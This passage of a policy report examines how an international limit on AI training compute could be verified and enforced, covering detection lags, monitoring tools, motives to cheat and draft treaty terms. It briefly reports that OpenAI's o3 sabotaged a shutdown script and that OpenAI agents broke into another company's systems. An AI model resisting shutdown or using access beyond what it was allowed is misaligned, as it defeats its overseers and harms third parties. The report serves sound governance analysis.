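If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, ten thousand chips perform 4 × 10^18, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. Real rates depend on the chip and on how much time it spends waiting for data. The table gives the times for other runs on the same assumption.

| Size of run (FLOP) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
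|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 7.9 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 7.9 years | 290 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed size. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, another proposal at 10^25 and the other two at 10^27. A low limit stops weaker models but is harder to police. A site with 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to break a limit of 10^27, but only three days to break one of 10^24. A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites might well miss, could break the lower limit in a month. Enforcing that limit would therefore require monitoring much smaller sites. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for monitoring down to 16 H100s, which would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

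Both proposals with a limit of 10^27 FLOP also cap how fast a group of chips may run, one at 10^19 FLOP per second and the other at 10^20. At full speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years under the lower cap and almost four months under the higher one. The caps give inspectors a minimum time to notice a breach, but only at sites that obey them.

Better algorithms shorten these times. After a threefold gain in efficiency, developers could match the original 10^26 model with a third of the compute. Ten thousand chips would finish in about 96 days instead of 290, and 100,000 chips in about 10 days. About 3,300 chips could train the model in 290 days, at a site too small for satellites to find reliably. The run would also use only 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a limit of 10^26 would no longer prohibit it. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, or restrict the research that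 makes training more efficient.

### What delay could an agreement tolerate?

Governments took years to detect the main secret or disguised violations described earlier. The table compares those delays with a common measure of AI progress, the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long they take a human. The two doubling times for this length, one fast and one slower, are assumptions.

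| Violation | First breach | Enough evidence to act | Detection lag | Doublings during the lag, one every 4 months | Doublings during the lag, one every 7 months | From first breach to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | March 1975 | October 1989 | About 15 years | 45 | 26 | 17 years, to Russia's admission |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Early 1981 | July 1983 | 2 to 2.5 years | 6 to 7.5 | 3 to 4 | 8 years, to the Soviet promise to demolish it |
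| 9M729 missile | 2008 | Late 2011 | About 3 years | 9 | 5 | 11 years, to the end of the treaty |

After two years, AI systems that could do one-hour tasks would be able to do 64-hour tasks at the faster rate and about 11-hour tasks at the slower rate. A secret project would probably advance more slowly, because it would have fewer chips and researchers than a whole industry. But if the other states had stopped, it would still gain on them.

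How quickly a state needs to detect cheating also depends on whether it is ahead. Suppose Chinese models trail American ones by six months, and either country would keep its normal pace if it cheated. If China cheated while the United States paused, it would need six months to catch up. If the United States cheated while China paused, China would fall further behind from the first day. The trailing state therefore needs faster detection and has more reason to insist on strict monitoring.

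The gap between American and Chinese models may differ from the gap in chips. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China's own chips were "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. But Chinese developers could buy some American chips under licence, and had been able to rent others in data centres abroad.

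Detection also has to leave time for a response. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the national security website War on the Rocks, that finding a banned training run after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". The Soviet Union could undo its violation by demolishing the Krasnoyarsk radar, but nobody can be sure of having deleted every copy of a model.

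Suppose that the other states need 30 days to confirm a suspicion and 60 days to agree on a response and carry it out. If the run takes 290 days, they must detect it within 200. If algorithms become three times as efficient, they must detect it within six. If the violator has 100,000 chips, the run ends in 29 days, before the other states can respond. Ninety days is optimistic, given that the United States waited more than a year to confront Russia about the 9M729.

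Cheating at a large declared data centre would have to be detected within a few days at most. The chips are already in place, so a state could break out without building anything, and only continuous monitoring would catch it in time. At a hidden site, the other states would do best to find the chips before a training run began, while the violator was still acquiring them or constructing the building. The negotiators of the ABM Treaty took a similar approach when they limited radars that took years to build.

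These deadlines matter most if one finished model gives its owner a lasting lead, as in the earlier version of the repeated game. Otherwise, the threat that the others will resume training may be enough to deter cheating, even if detection takes many months. Nobody has shown which case applies to AI, and the answer could change as systems improve.

### Which checks are ready?

Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, but that the vast majority of the methods need years of research first. They had little reason to exaggerate the difficulties of a halt, because both worked on this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that advanced AI will most likely kill everyone if development continues under present conditions. The table draws on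 their survey, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of it and, for new chips, Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Check | What it would show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Declared chips are there and stay there | Almost immediate, if states allow access |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | New chips go only to monitored sites | Feasible now, because few companies make them |
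| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | The chips can serve users but cannot efficiently train a large model together | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Re-running a sample of logged work | The logs are accurate | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Secure processors attached to chips | The chips did the work that the operator declared | Under two years to design and test one version |
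| Whistleblower schemes and interviews | Undeclared projects and false statements | Strong precedents in other fields |

Harack and colleagues think in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues) still described methods of varying maturity and called for more research and testing.

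Most of the technical checks work only on chips that inspectors already know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests combining satellite images with inspections of suspect sites to find hidden chips. It adds that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still be effective if a project used relatively small sites.

For limits on research, Scher lists 28 possible measures, some of them far from ready. Governments could pay whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. The American financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Auditors could work permanently inside AI companies, as inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. International inspectors could search suspect sites at short notice. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can already demand such a search,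 but none ever has, so having the right may do little to shorten the lag.

Governments have made only a small start on detection. In 2026 a US House committee approved a bill to require location tracking in exported chips, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. The bill is meant to enforce American export controls, not a treaty. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Later in November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this.

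The checks that states could use soonest also tend to put the most secrets at risk. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. But a government would have to let foreign inspectors into buildings that might also be used for secret military work.

### Does better monitoring mean better spying?

Daley argues that improvements in monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. His example is an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without banning any. To check a declaration, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. They could then work out how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

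Coe and Vaynman described the same trade-off for military bases, and *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) applied it to new monitoring technologies. Daley adds that fear of spying and doubts about compliance make each other worse. Inspectors can store data and analyse it years later with better AI, so a cautious state hands over less. The other side is then less certain about compliance and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying.

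Domestic opponents can also use any remaining doubt to demand stricter checks. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed later that year was only a partial ban that left out underground tests.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He admits this may not be possible against a hostile government. Researchers have so far measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. Daley also wants joint tests of monitoring systems before governments commit themselves to negotiating positions. Scientists did this for the nuclear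 test ban, but it took two decades.

Two weeks before Daley's article, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argued the opposite, that the two countries should accept the exposure. Each would send inspectors into the other's leading AI companies, with access to internal messages, code and records of chip use. On this view, the companies have few secrets to lose, because staff change jobs and publish research, and spies can steal much of the rest. The article also cites the decades in which American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases.

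That comparison is flawed because inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build them, but inspectors who read a company's code would learn how to train its models. A trailing country could use that knowledge to catch up, or to cheat more effectively later. The article also suggests that either country could use export controls or sabotage to slow the other's AI development if the other refused inspections. But a government that expects sabotage has good reason to keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres.

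The plan makes more sense if both governments fear AI far more than they fear losing secrets. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) likewise expect the transparency states allow to depend on how great they think the risks are.

Engineers are trying to reduce what inspectors would have to see. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that record a digital fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand some of the original data, and a secure facility would check it without showing it to the auditor. The paper estimates that a prototype would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The prototype would still have to be developed into a device that two rival governments agreed to trust.

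The INF Treaty offers a precedent for what Daley wants, because the scanner at the Soviet factory gate showed inspectors whether a missile was legal and little else. Limits on data flow between groups of chips could work similarly, because large training runs need much faster connections than answering users' questions does. Inspectors could check the connections without reading any code. But this check might not stay reliable for long, because researchers are finding ways to train models over slower connections, while the differences between banned and permitted missiles were fixed.

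## Do the historical motives for defection apply to AI?

Detection matters only if some government wants to cheat. In the earlier cases, governments defected because they wanted the weapon and thought they could get away with it, or because they distrusted the other side, resented the terms, gave in to a domestic faction or saw countries outside the treaty arm. Most of these motives already exist in the rivalry between the United States and China over AI. Some work differently with AI, because it earns money and may endanger the country that builds it.

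### Is the prize worth the risk?

Several earlier violators stood to gain little. Historians could not establish whom the Soviet germ weapons were for, and the Krasnoyarsk radar violation mainly saved money on construction. Leaders expect far more from AI. In September 2026 President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) notes that China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

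Some of AI's military value is already visible. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites two disclosures by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, and that roughly four of the intrusions had succeeded. In April 2026 it announced that a new model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in operating systems and browsers. A government that had such a model while its rivals held back could exploit the flaws before anyone repaired them.

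It is harder to say what a state would gain by secretly training a model beyond an agreed limit. Much of AI's value is commercial, and a company could not sell a banned model for long without rivals asking how it had become so good. Commercial value therefore gives a state more reason to withdraw openly than to cheat in secret. It also means that an AI slowdown would cost its members revenue, whereas the naval treaties saved Japan money in the 1920s.

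A cheater's odds of being caught depend on whether it needs a large data centre or only a research team. Dodge and Hochberg think that leaks in American export controls show that no AI limit could be enforced. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. These cases are good evidence that buyers look for gaps, but weaker evidence that a state could hide a violation, since Reuters found the entities in public tender documents. China also never accepted the controls, so evading them does not break a Chinese promise.

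### Distrust and unequal terms

Soviet officials told their scientists that the Americans were cheating too. American and Chinese officials could now say something similar. The US Treasury has sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups for allegedly stealing trade secrets, an accusation that China's commerce ministry says has no factual basis, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. Sky News Arabia (2026) reports that Washington also says Beijing has not kept a promise to ease supplies of rare earths. Such accusations have not ended the two countries' trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. But either side can notice when a shipment is missing and retaliate in kind, which is harder to do with a hidden training run.

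Resentment of unequal terms is a stronger motive, and it resembles Japan's. The researcher Leia Wang told CBS News that China's government sees calls for slower development as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". Some American advocates have given it grounds for that view. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the United States and its partners should keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", so that they would have room to slow down. In November, days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

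Dodge and Hochberg worry about the opposite, that a slowdown would let China catch up. Which fear is justified depends on the terms. If an agreement capped training runs at a level above China's present models, China could advance to the cap, the American lead would shrink, and the United States might come to regret the agreement. If it halted all development at once, China would stay behind for as long as the agreement held and would have Japan's reason to resent it.

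### Who wants to carry on?

In Japan, the navy's Fleet Faction gained from the end of the limits. AI companies are the obvious equivalent, since their income depends on better models, but in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development and leading politicians refused. US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushed regulation would mean the United States "will lose the race to China". In November Trump said he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

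So far, elected leaders have resisted a slowdown more than these two companies have. That could change if a real limit threatened their revenue. The companies' motives are also under suspicion. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said at a Hong Kong forum that evidence and the market should set the pace, not appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, put development above everything else.

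American policy on AI may change. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress in November to pause advanced AI development. A later president might sign an agreement that Trump would not, and the president after that might leave it, as happened with the Iran deal.

Growth outside an agreement is a smaller problem at present, because few countries can train the most capable models. But developers elsewhere can build on published models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and firms including Microsoft and Huawei added it to their services within weeks. An agreement between the United States and China would lose value if developers in other countries kept improving published models. The few companies that make advanced chips could slow those developers down, but only if the chip companies' governments cooperated.

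### Pledges, pauses and talks in 2026

The clearest case of this motive in AI so far is that of a company, Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

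If Anthropic's pledge had been a treaty, the policy change would have been a withdrawal, not a violation, because the company made it openly. But unlike a state in a treaty, Anthropic had no promise of restraint from its rivals and could change its pledge alone and without notice. Its retreat suggests that restraint is hard to sustain while competitors are free to continue. That is a reason to want a binding agreement, but also to doubt that one would last.

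In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training without waiting for competitors to do the same. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it paused training of its latest models after further incidents, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. But both companies paused because their own systems had misbehaved, and no outsider had the right to check that they had stopped.

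On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as a way for firms to "self-police". The accord is not even a small-scale arms limit, because the companies did not agree to train smaller models and China has no way to enforce it.

So far, China and the United States have only held talks on AI. They held their first dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's visit to Washington that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

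Both sides had practical plans for the November round. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, proposed that the two governments first define a serious loss of control, then settle how quickly to report one and what should happen to a government that didn't.

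When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that some minimal safeguards would be good. Trump said they "didn't get into definitions", according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian news report. Their understanding that humans should remain involved in military decisions did not appear in any written statement. Taiwan's United Daily News (2026) reported that the two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether that round took place.

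Even a successful round would have been little evidence of whether an AI limit would hold. War on the Rocks classes the dialogue as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce misunderstanding between rivals, and notes that it has no verification or enforcement. The Cold War model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Both governments want to avoid an accidental war, so they give up little by keeping such a promise. The hotline proved useful, and Washington and Moscow built other arrangements on it over the following decades, but they negotiated their arms limits separately.

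### Would China sign and cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants international limits on AI because it plans to break them. They expect American courts and institutions to make American companies comply, and the Communist Party to make sure that Chinese companies don't. They also argue that China gains whenever the leader slows down, because it is behind in the most capable models and the chips that run them. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record as precedents. They recommend that the United States develop AI as fast as it can and deny China the chips, tools and expertise it needs.

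The older cases support part of this argument, because only closed governments hid or disguised their violations. Similarly, journalists, courts or departing staff would be less likely to expose a secret Chinese project than an American one.

China's government has rejected proposals for a slowdown, which it would be expected to welcome if it planned to sign one and cheat. As evidence of China's enthusiasm, Dodge and Hochberg mainly cite a July 2025 action plan and a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, but these concern common rules and shared technology rather than a cap on training. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown might be the wrong way to engage China. China currently looks more like Japan in 1934, which objected openly to the terms, than like the Soviet Union in 1972, which was content to sign.

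Dodge and Hochberg could answer that China objects only to American terms and would sign an agreement it had shaped. They do say that China will take part only if it expects an advantage, which is probably true of the United States as well. They base their claim that China intends to cheat mainly on its conduct under trade agreements. None of the ten defections compared earlier in this report was Chinese, though that may be partly because China has accepted few limits on its main forces.

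Their case also depends on the claim that meaningful verification is almost impossible. They say that Claude largely wrote the part of the article that makes this claim and that they edited it, so the claim is worth checking against other evidence. Their objection that inspectors cannot tell what a model is for would not apply to a cap on all large training runs. The article also recommends strict controls on chips, including those already in use. If the United States could track chips well enough to keep them from China, inspectors could use much of the same information to monitor a treaty.

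The strongest argument for refusing an agreement with China is that a later Chinese government, whatever China intends now, could start cheating with less risk of exposure than an American one. The Biological Weapons Convention shows how long the other parties might go on complying without knowing. This is a good reason to refuse an agreement without inspections, but a weaker reason to refuse one with them. China, in turn, has reason to worry about American withdrawal, because the United States has left three of the agreements described earlier after a change of president.

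### If the danger is shared

Some researchers think that advanced AI, unlike a battleship, might threaten the country that builds it, because its developers could lose control of it. Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, wrote that the danger of human extinction was "growing by the day". Xi warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control". If leaders believed this, they would have a reason to hold back even without inspectors.

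The strength of this argument depends on the size of the danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each country's AI programme has a chance r of causing a disaster in which each country would lose 50. A country that races alone gains 2, and one that falls behind loses 5. If both race, neither gets ahead.

If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice only when (1 − r) × 2 is greater than r × 50, that is, when r is below about 3.8 per cent. If the rival races, holding back reduces the danger but leaves the country behind, so it is the better choice only when r × 50 is greater than 5, that is, when r is above 10 per cent.

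| Chance of disaster from each programme | Better choice if the rival holds back | Better choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Race | Race |
| 6% | Hold back | Race |
| 12% | Hold back | Hold back |

At 2 per cent, both countries would be safer if both held back, yet each races whatever the other does. This is a "prisoner's dilemma", which is how Alex Capri, a lecturer in Singapore quoted by CBS News, describes the present rivalry. At 12 per cent, neither country needs a treaty. An agreement would help most at 6 per cent, because neither country would want to cheat if it could be sure that the other was complying. Inspectors would then be needed mainly to provide that assurance.

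Leaders' motives depend on the danger they believe in, and they do not seem to agree on it. Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" in September and said in November that the technology was "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements". Chinese leaders warn of losing control but do not want to slow down. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests "AI safety in parallel", in which each country keeps developing AI but reduces the risks for the sake of its own security. This would not require trust, but it would not slow AI.

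History also gives some reason to doubt that danger to the builder is enough to ensure restraint. The Soviet germ weapons programme continued for more than a decade after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. People who accept that AI is dangerous do not always favour restraint either. Dodge and Hochberg cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. Dodge and Hochberg call control over the spread of such technology "incredibly important", but they recommend going as quickly as possible.

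Supporters of the shared-danger argument can reply that an anthrax leak kills people in one city, whereas a failure of AI control might kill everyone, including the leaders who made the decision. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic also suggest that visible failures can change behaviour quickly. Governments have not yet faced a failure serious enough to test this.

### If the winner stays ahead

Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins implies that the loser might never catch up. If so, the older treaties are a poor guide to how a state could retaliate. The United States could outbuild Japan and match Russia's banned missile, but a state that had permanently lost the AI race could not respond in this way, as in the repeated game where one side gains a lasting lead.

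A lead may not be so secure. Only the United States had nuclear weapons in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. DeepSeek's R1 was good enough for many tasks that leading American models performed, and it reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. Research spreads, and followers can learn from models that the leader releases. A trailing state that feared permanent defeat would also have a strong reason to accept limits if they bound the leader too.

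AI might still be an exception to this pattern if it sped up its own development. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who opposes a slowdown, says that AI systems have already begun to help build their successors. If this sped up enough, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. Even then, the earlier cases would still help show how governments hide violations and how slowly others react. A slow reaction would do far more harm with AI than it did when the violation was a radar or a cruise missile.

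## Which terms would make an AI agreement harder to break or leave?

The right terms can expose violations sooner and give an unhappy member alternatives to cheating or leaving. But no treaty clause will stop a government from doing either if it believes it can win a lasting lead and sees little danger in trying. The table lists eight terms that the older cases suggest.

| Term | Failure it answers | Main cost |
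|---|---|---|
| Notice period | An exit catches the other members unprepared | Binds a member while an outsider or a cheater gains on it |
| Fixed term | Limits outlive the conditions they suited, as in the INF Treaty once China had armed | Limits lapse if the parties cannot agree, as New START's did |
| Standing consultative commission | The INF Treaty's commission did not meet for sixteen years | A violator can use the meetings to stall, as the Soviet Union did over Krasnoyarsk |
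| Graduated penalties | European governments had no small penalty for Iran's small breaches in 2019 | A violator may accept a small penalty as the price of cheating |
| Adjustment when non-parties advance | Members leave because they cannot respond to an outsider | Limits keep rising for everyone, as in 1938 |
| Scheduled revision of limits | Navies competed in cruisers, which the Washington Treaty left open | Each revision reopens the bargain |
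| Challenge inspections | Nobody had a right to enter Biopreparat's institutes | Inspectors may learn unrelated secrets |
| Protection for insiders | Foreign governments had to wait for a Soviet scientist to flee | Governments may see it as a reward for treason |

### Notice and duration

Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied exit clauses in 86 international agreements, including how a right to withdraw can encourage states to join. According to Finke, a four-month notice period would fall at the 28th percentile of their sample, so most of the agreements require at least that much. Four months would be ordinary for an arms treaty, since the ABM and INF treaties required six months and the Biological Weapons Convention requires three.

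The length of the notice period matters less than what the departing state may do during it. An AI agreement could forbid states from suspending their obligations during that period, since suspension made the INF Treaty's notice period almost useless, and could keep inspectors in the data centres until the last day. Without inspectors, a state with 10,000 chips could start a run of 10^26 FLOP on the day it gave twelve months' notice and finish more than two months before its withdrawal took effect.

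The agreement should also settle whether one state's notice of withdrawal frees the others. After Japan gave notice, the Washington Treaty ended on the same date for all five powers. If each member had to give its own notice, a state that waited a month to follow another out would stay bound a month longer than the state it was worried about.

A fixed term lets governments reconsider an agreement, but it matters what happens if they do nothing when the term ends. New START lapsed because its parties didn't agree on a replacement. The Washington Treaty would have continued past 1936 if no party had acted, so a government had to take responsibility for ending it.

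An AI pause may also become less stable the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Even if both comply, their computing capacity grows during the pause, so a secret project would need less time each year to reach the level at which AI was paused. Suppose a country doubles its chips every year. A computation that would take 290 days at the start of the pause would take nine days after five years. By then, the other country would have almost no warning of cheating, even under terms that gave it enough in the first year.

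*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that compute left unused under an agreement could cause extremely fast development once the limits lapse. In one scenario the paper models, a twelve-month pause by a single developer lowers total risk if it begins early but raises it if it begins after about the thirteenth month. The result for early pauses assumes that risk grows only in proportion to the speed of development. If very fast development is disproportionately dangerous, catching up after a pause could cancel the benefit. Raising the limit in steps, as Finke suggests, would reduce this problem.

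### Moving the limits

The parties could agree to lower the cap on training compute every year unless they vote to hold it, so that the cap keeps up with better algorithms without a new negotiation each time. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead proposes setting the limit by how long a rule-breaker would need to reach dangerous capabilities, much as the Iran deal aimed to keep Iran a year from a bomb. This would focus the parties on the right danger, but they could count operations more easily than agree on a breakout time, since nobody knows exactly which capabilities are dangerous or how fast a secret project would reach them.

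Raising the cap in response to an outsider is riskier. When the naval powers raised their battleship limit in 1938, the result was larger battleships. If members of an AI agreement raised their cap, they would be training the models they had agreed were too dangerous to build, so the agreement could fail at its purpose without anyone leaving. Cutting off the outsider's supply of chips would be a safer first response.

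### The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Scher and colleagues published the most detailed draft agreement in November 2025. It bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans further training of older models above 10^23 FLOP, because developers had already built between 50 and 100 models beyond the 10^24 limit and released many of them. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities.

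Under these rules, a civilian front like Biopreparat would be of little use, because civilian data centres would face the same limits as military ones. But the draft also allows lighter monitoring at sensitive sites, and Scher and colleagues mention military and intelligence data centres as examples. The military institutes were the part of the germ programme that Western inspectors never got to visit in the 1990s.

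The provision for challenge inspections has a worse flaw. The Executive Council could call up to twenty inspections a year in each country, and a suspected site would have to open within 24 hours. But the council would act only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself, as the Soviet Union could under the Biological Weapons Convention. An AI agreement could adapt the Iran deal's snapback by letting an inspection go ahead unless a large majority objected, though that would require a council with more than two members.

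Insiders would get better protection than they had in 1989. The draft offers asylum to people who report violations and to their families, and it cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop them from reporting. The asylum has precedents in American law. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues leave out cash rewards, which governments might see as paying citizens to betray their country. Even a generous offer helps only people who know about a violation and can reach a foreign official, and few employees of the Soviet germ institutes officially knew what their work was for.

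Under the draft agreement, a member accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Penalties would start with closer monitoring, then escalate to sanctions, the surrender of hardware, and finally sabotage and military strikes. Since an accused great power could block action by the council, the draft lets any member with credible evidence use force alone as a last resort, and the others promise not to retaliate. It is hard to believe that this promise would stop China or the United States from retaliating after an air strike on its data centres. The penalties are therefore more credible against small states than against these two countries, which the agreement most needs to restrain.

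The agreement would have no end date. A member could leave on twelve months' notice if its supreme interests were in jeopardy, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Japan in 1934 would not have scrapped its fleet to leave a naval treaty lawfully. In the repeated game, this requirement makes lawful withdrawal much less attractive but does nothing to deter secret cheating, so it could lead a dissatisfied member to violate the agreement instead of leaving lawfully.

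Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the two powers permanently shut down each other's clusters. These would work without the cooperation of the country that left, but each government would have to trust its main rival with the power to shut down part of its economy.

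The draft deals better with countries that don't join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China alone might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore propose denying chips and chip-making equipment to every country outside the agreement.

A conference would review the limits every three years. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change them immediately for thirty days. After the thirty days, either power could veto the change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and they would ban the research behind this trend. If the ban failed completely, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take less than 10^22 after a little more than four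 years, and nobody would have to report the training run.

In *Is a pause enforceable?*, Otto and Koopmanschap (2026) ask whether every cap on compute has a breakdown point, below which training runs become too small to police. For the MIRI draft, the answer depends on whether governments can restrain research as well as they can track chips, and research is much harder to monitor.

The Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects more broadly that American power did more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Four more countries have built them since the treaty began, and most American allies held back because they expected the United States to defend them. The better statistical work suggests that the treaty had some effect, but the point about allies is fair. It suggests that members of an AI agreement would need some other way to feel secure, and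 the draft offers them little beyond the promise that their rivals have stopped too.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, doubt that governments should act so early. They would prepare now, partly by developing verification tools, and steer companies away from the riskiest research only if AI systems crossed set thresholds in automating AI research. They are not certain that even this would do more good than harm. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must also control how people use it, which is harder than stopping its training. This is a good argument against waiting for a threshold, provided the verification tools are ready when the limits begin.

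### Finke's five years and four months

Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries sign a cap on training compute while some weaker developers stay outside. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

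Finke takes this structure from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first promised to study the problem and left binding limits for later. His version applies limits from the start and leaves only the conditions for lifting them for later. This suits AI because experts do not yet agree on what would make its development safe.

The agreement is weakest in its fifth year, when a country that wanted to leave, as Japan did in 1934, would not need to give notice. It could refuse to agree on conditions or an extension. Finke warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse will spend the time preparing to race, and that interest groups will concentrate their lobbying on the renewal. He suggests that a chosen group of members could approve the next phase without the rest. But their decision would hardly bind China if China were outside the group, and China could veto it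 if it were inside.

The four-month notice period is meant for a crisis during the term. In Finke's scenario, a non-party that was well behind has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members need to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data centre takes twelve months, but one leading facility took only about four, and Finke sets the notice period to match.

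A simple check shows that this is too long for his own scenario. Suppose that the outsider needs B months to build, the members take s months to notice and r months to decide, and both sides then take equally long to train a model. The members stay ahead only if the notice is shorter than

B − s − r

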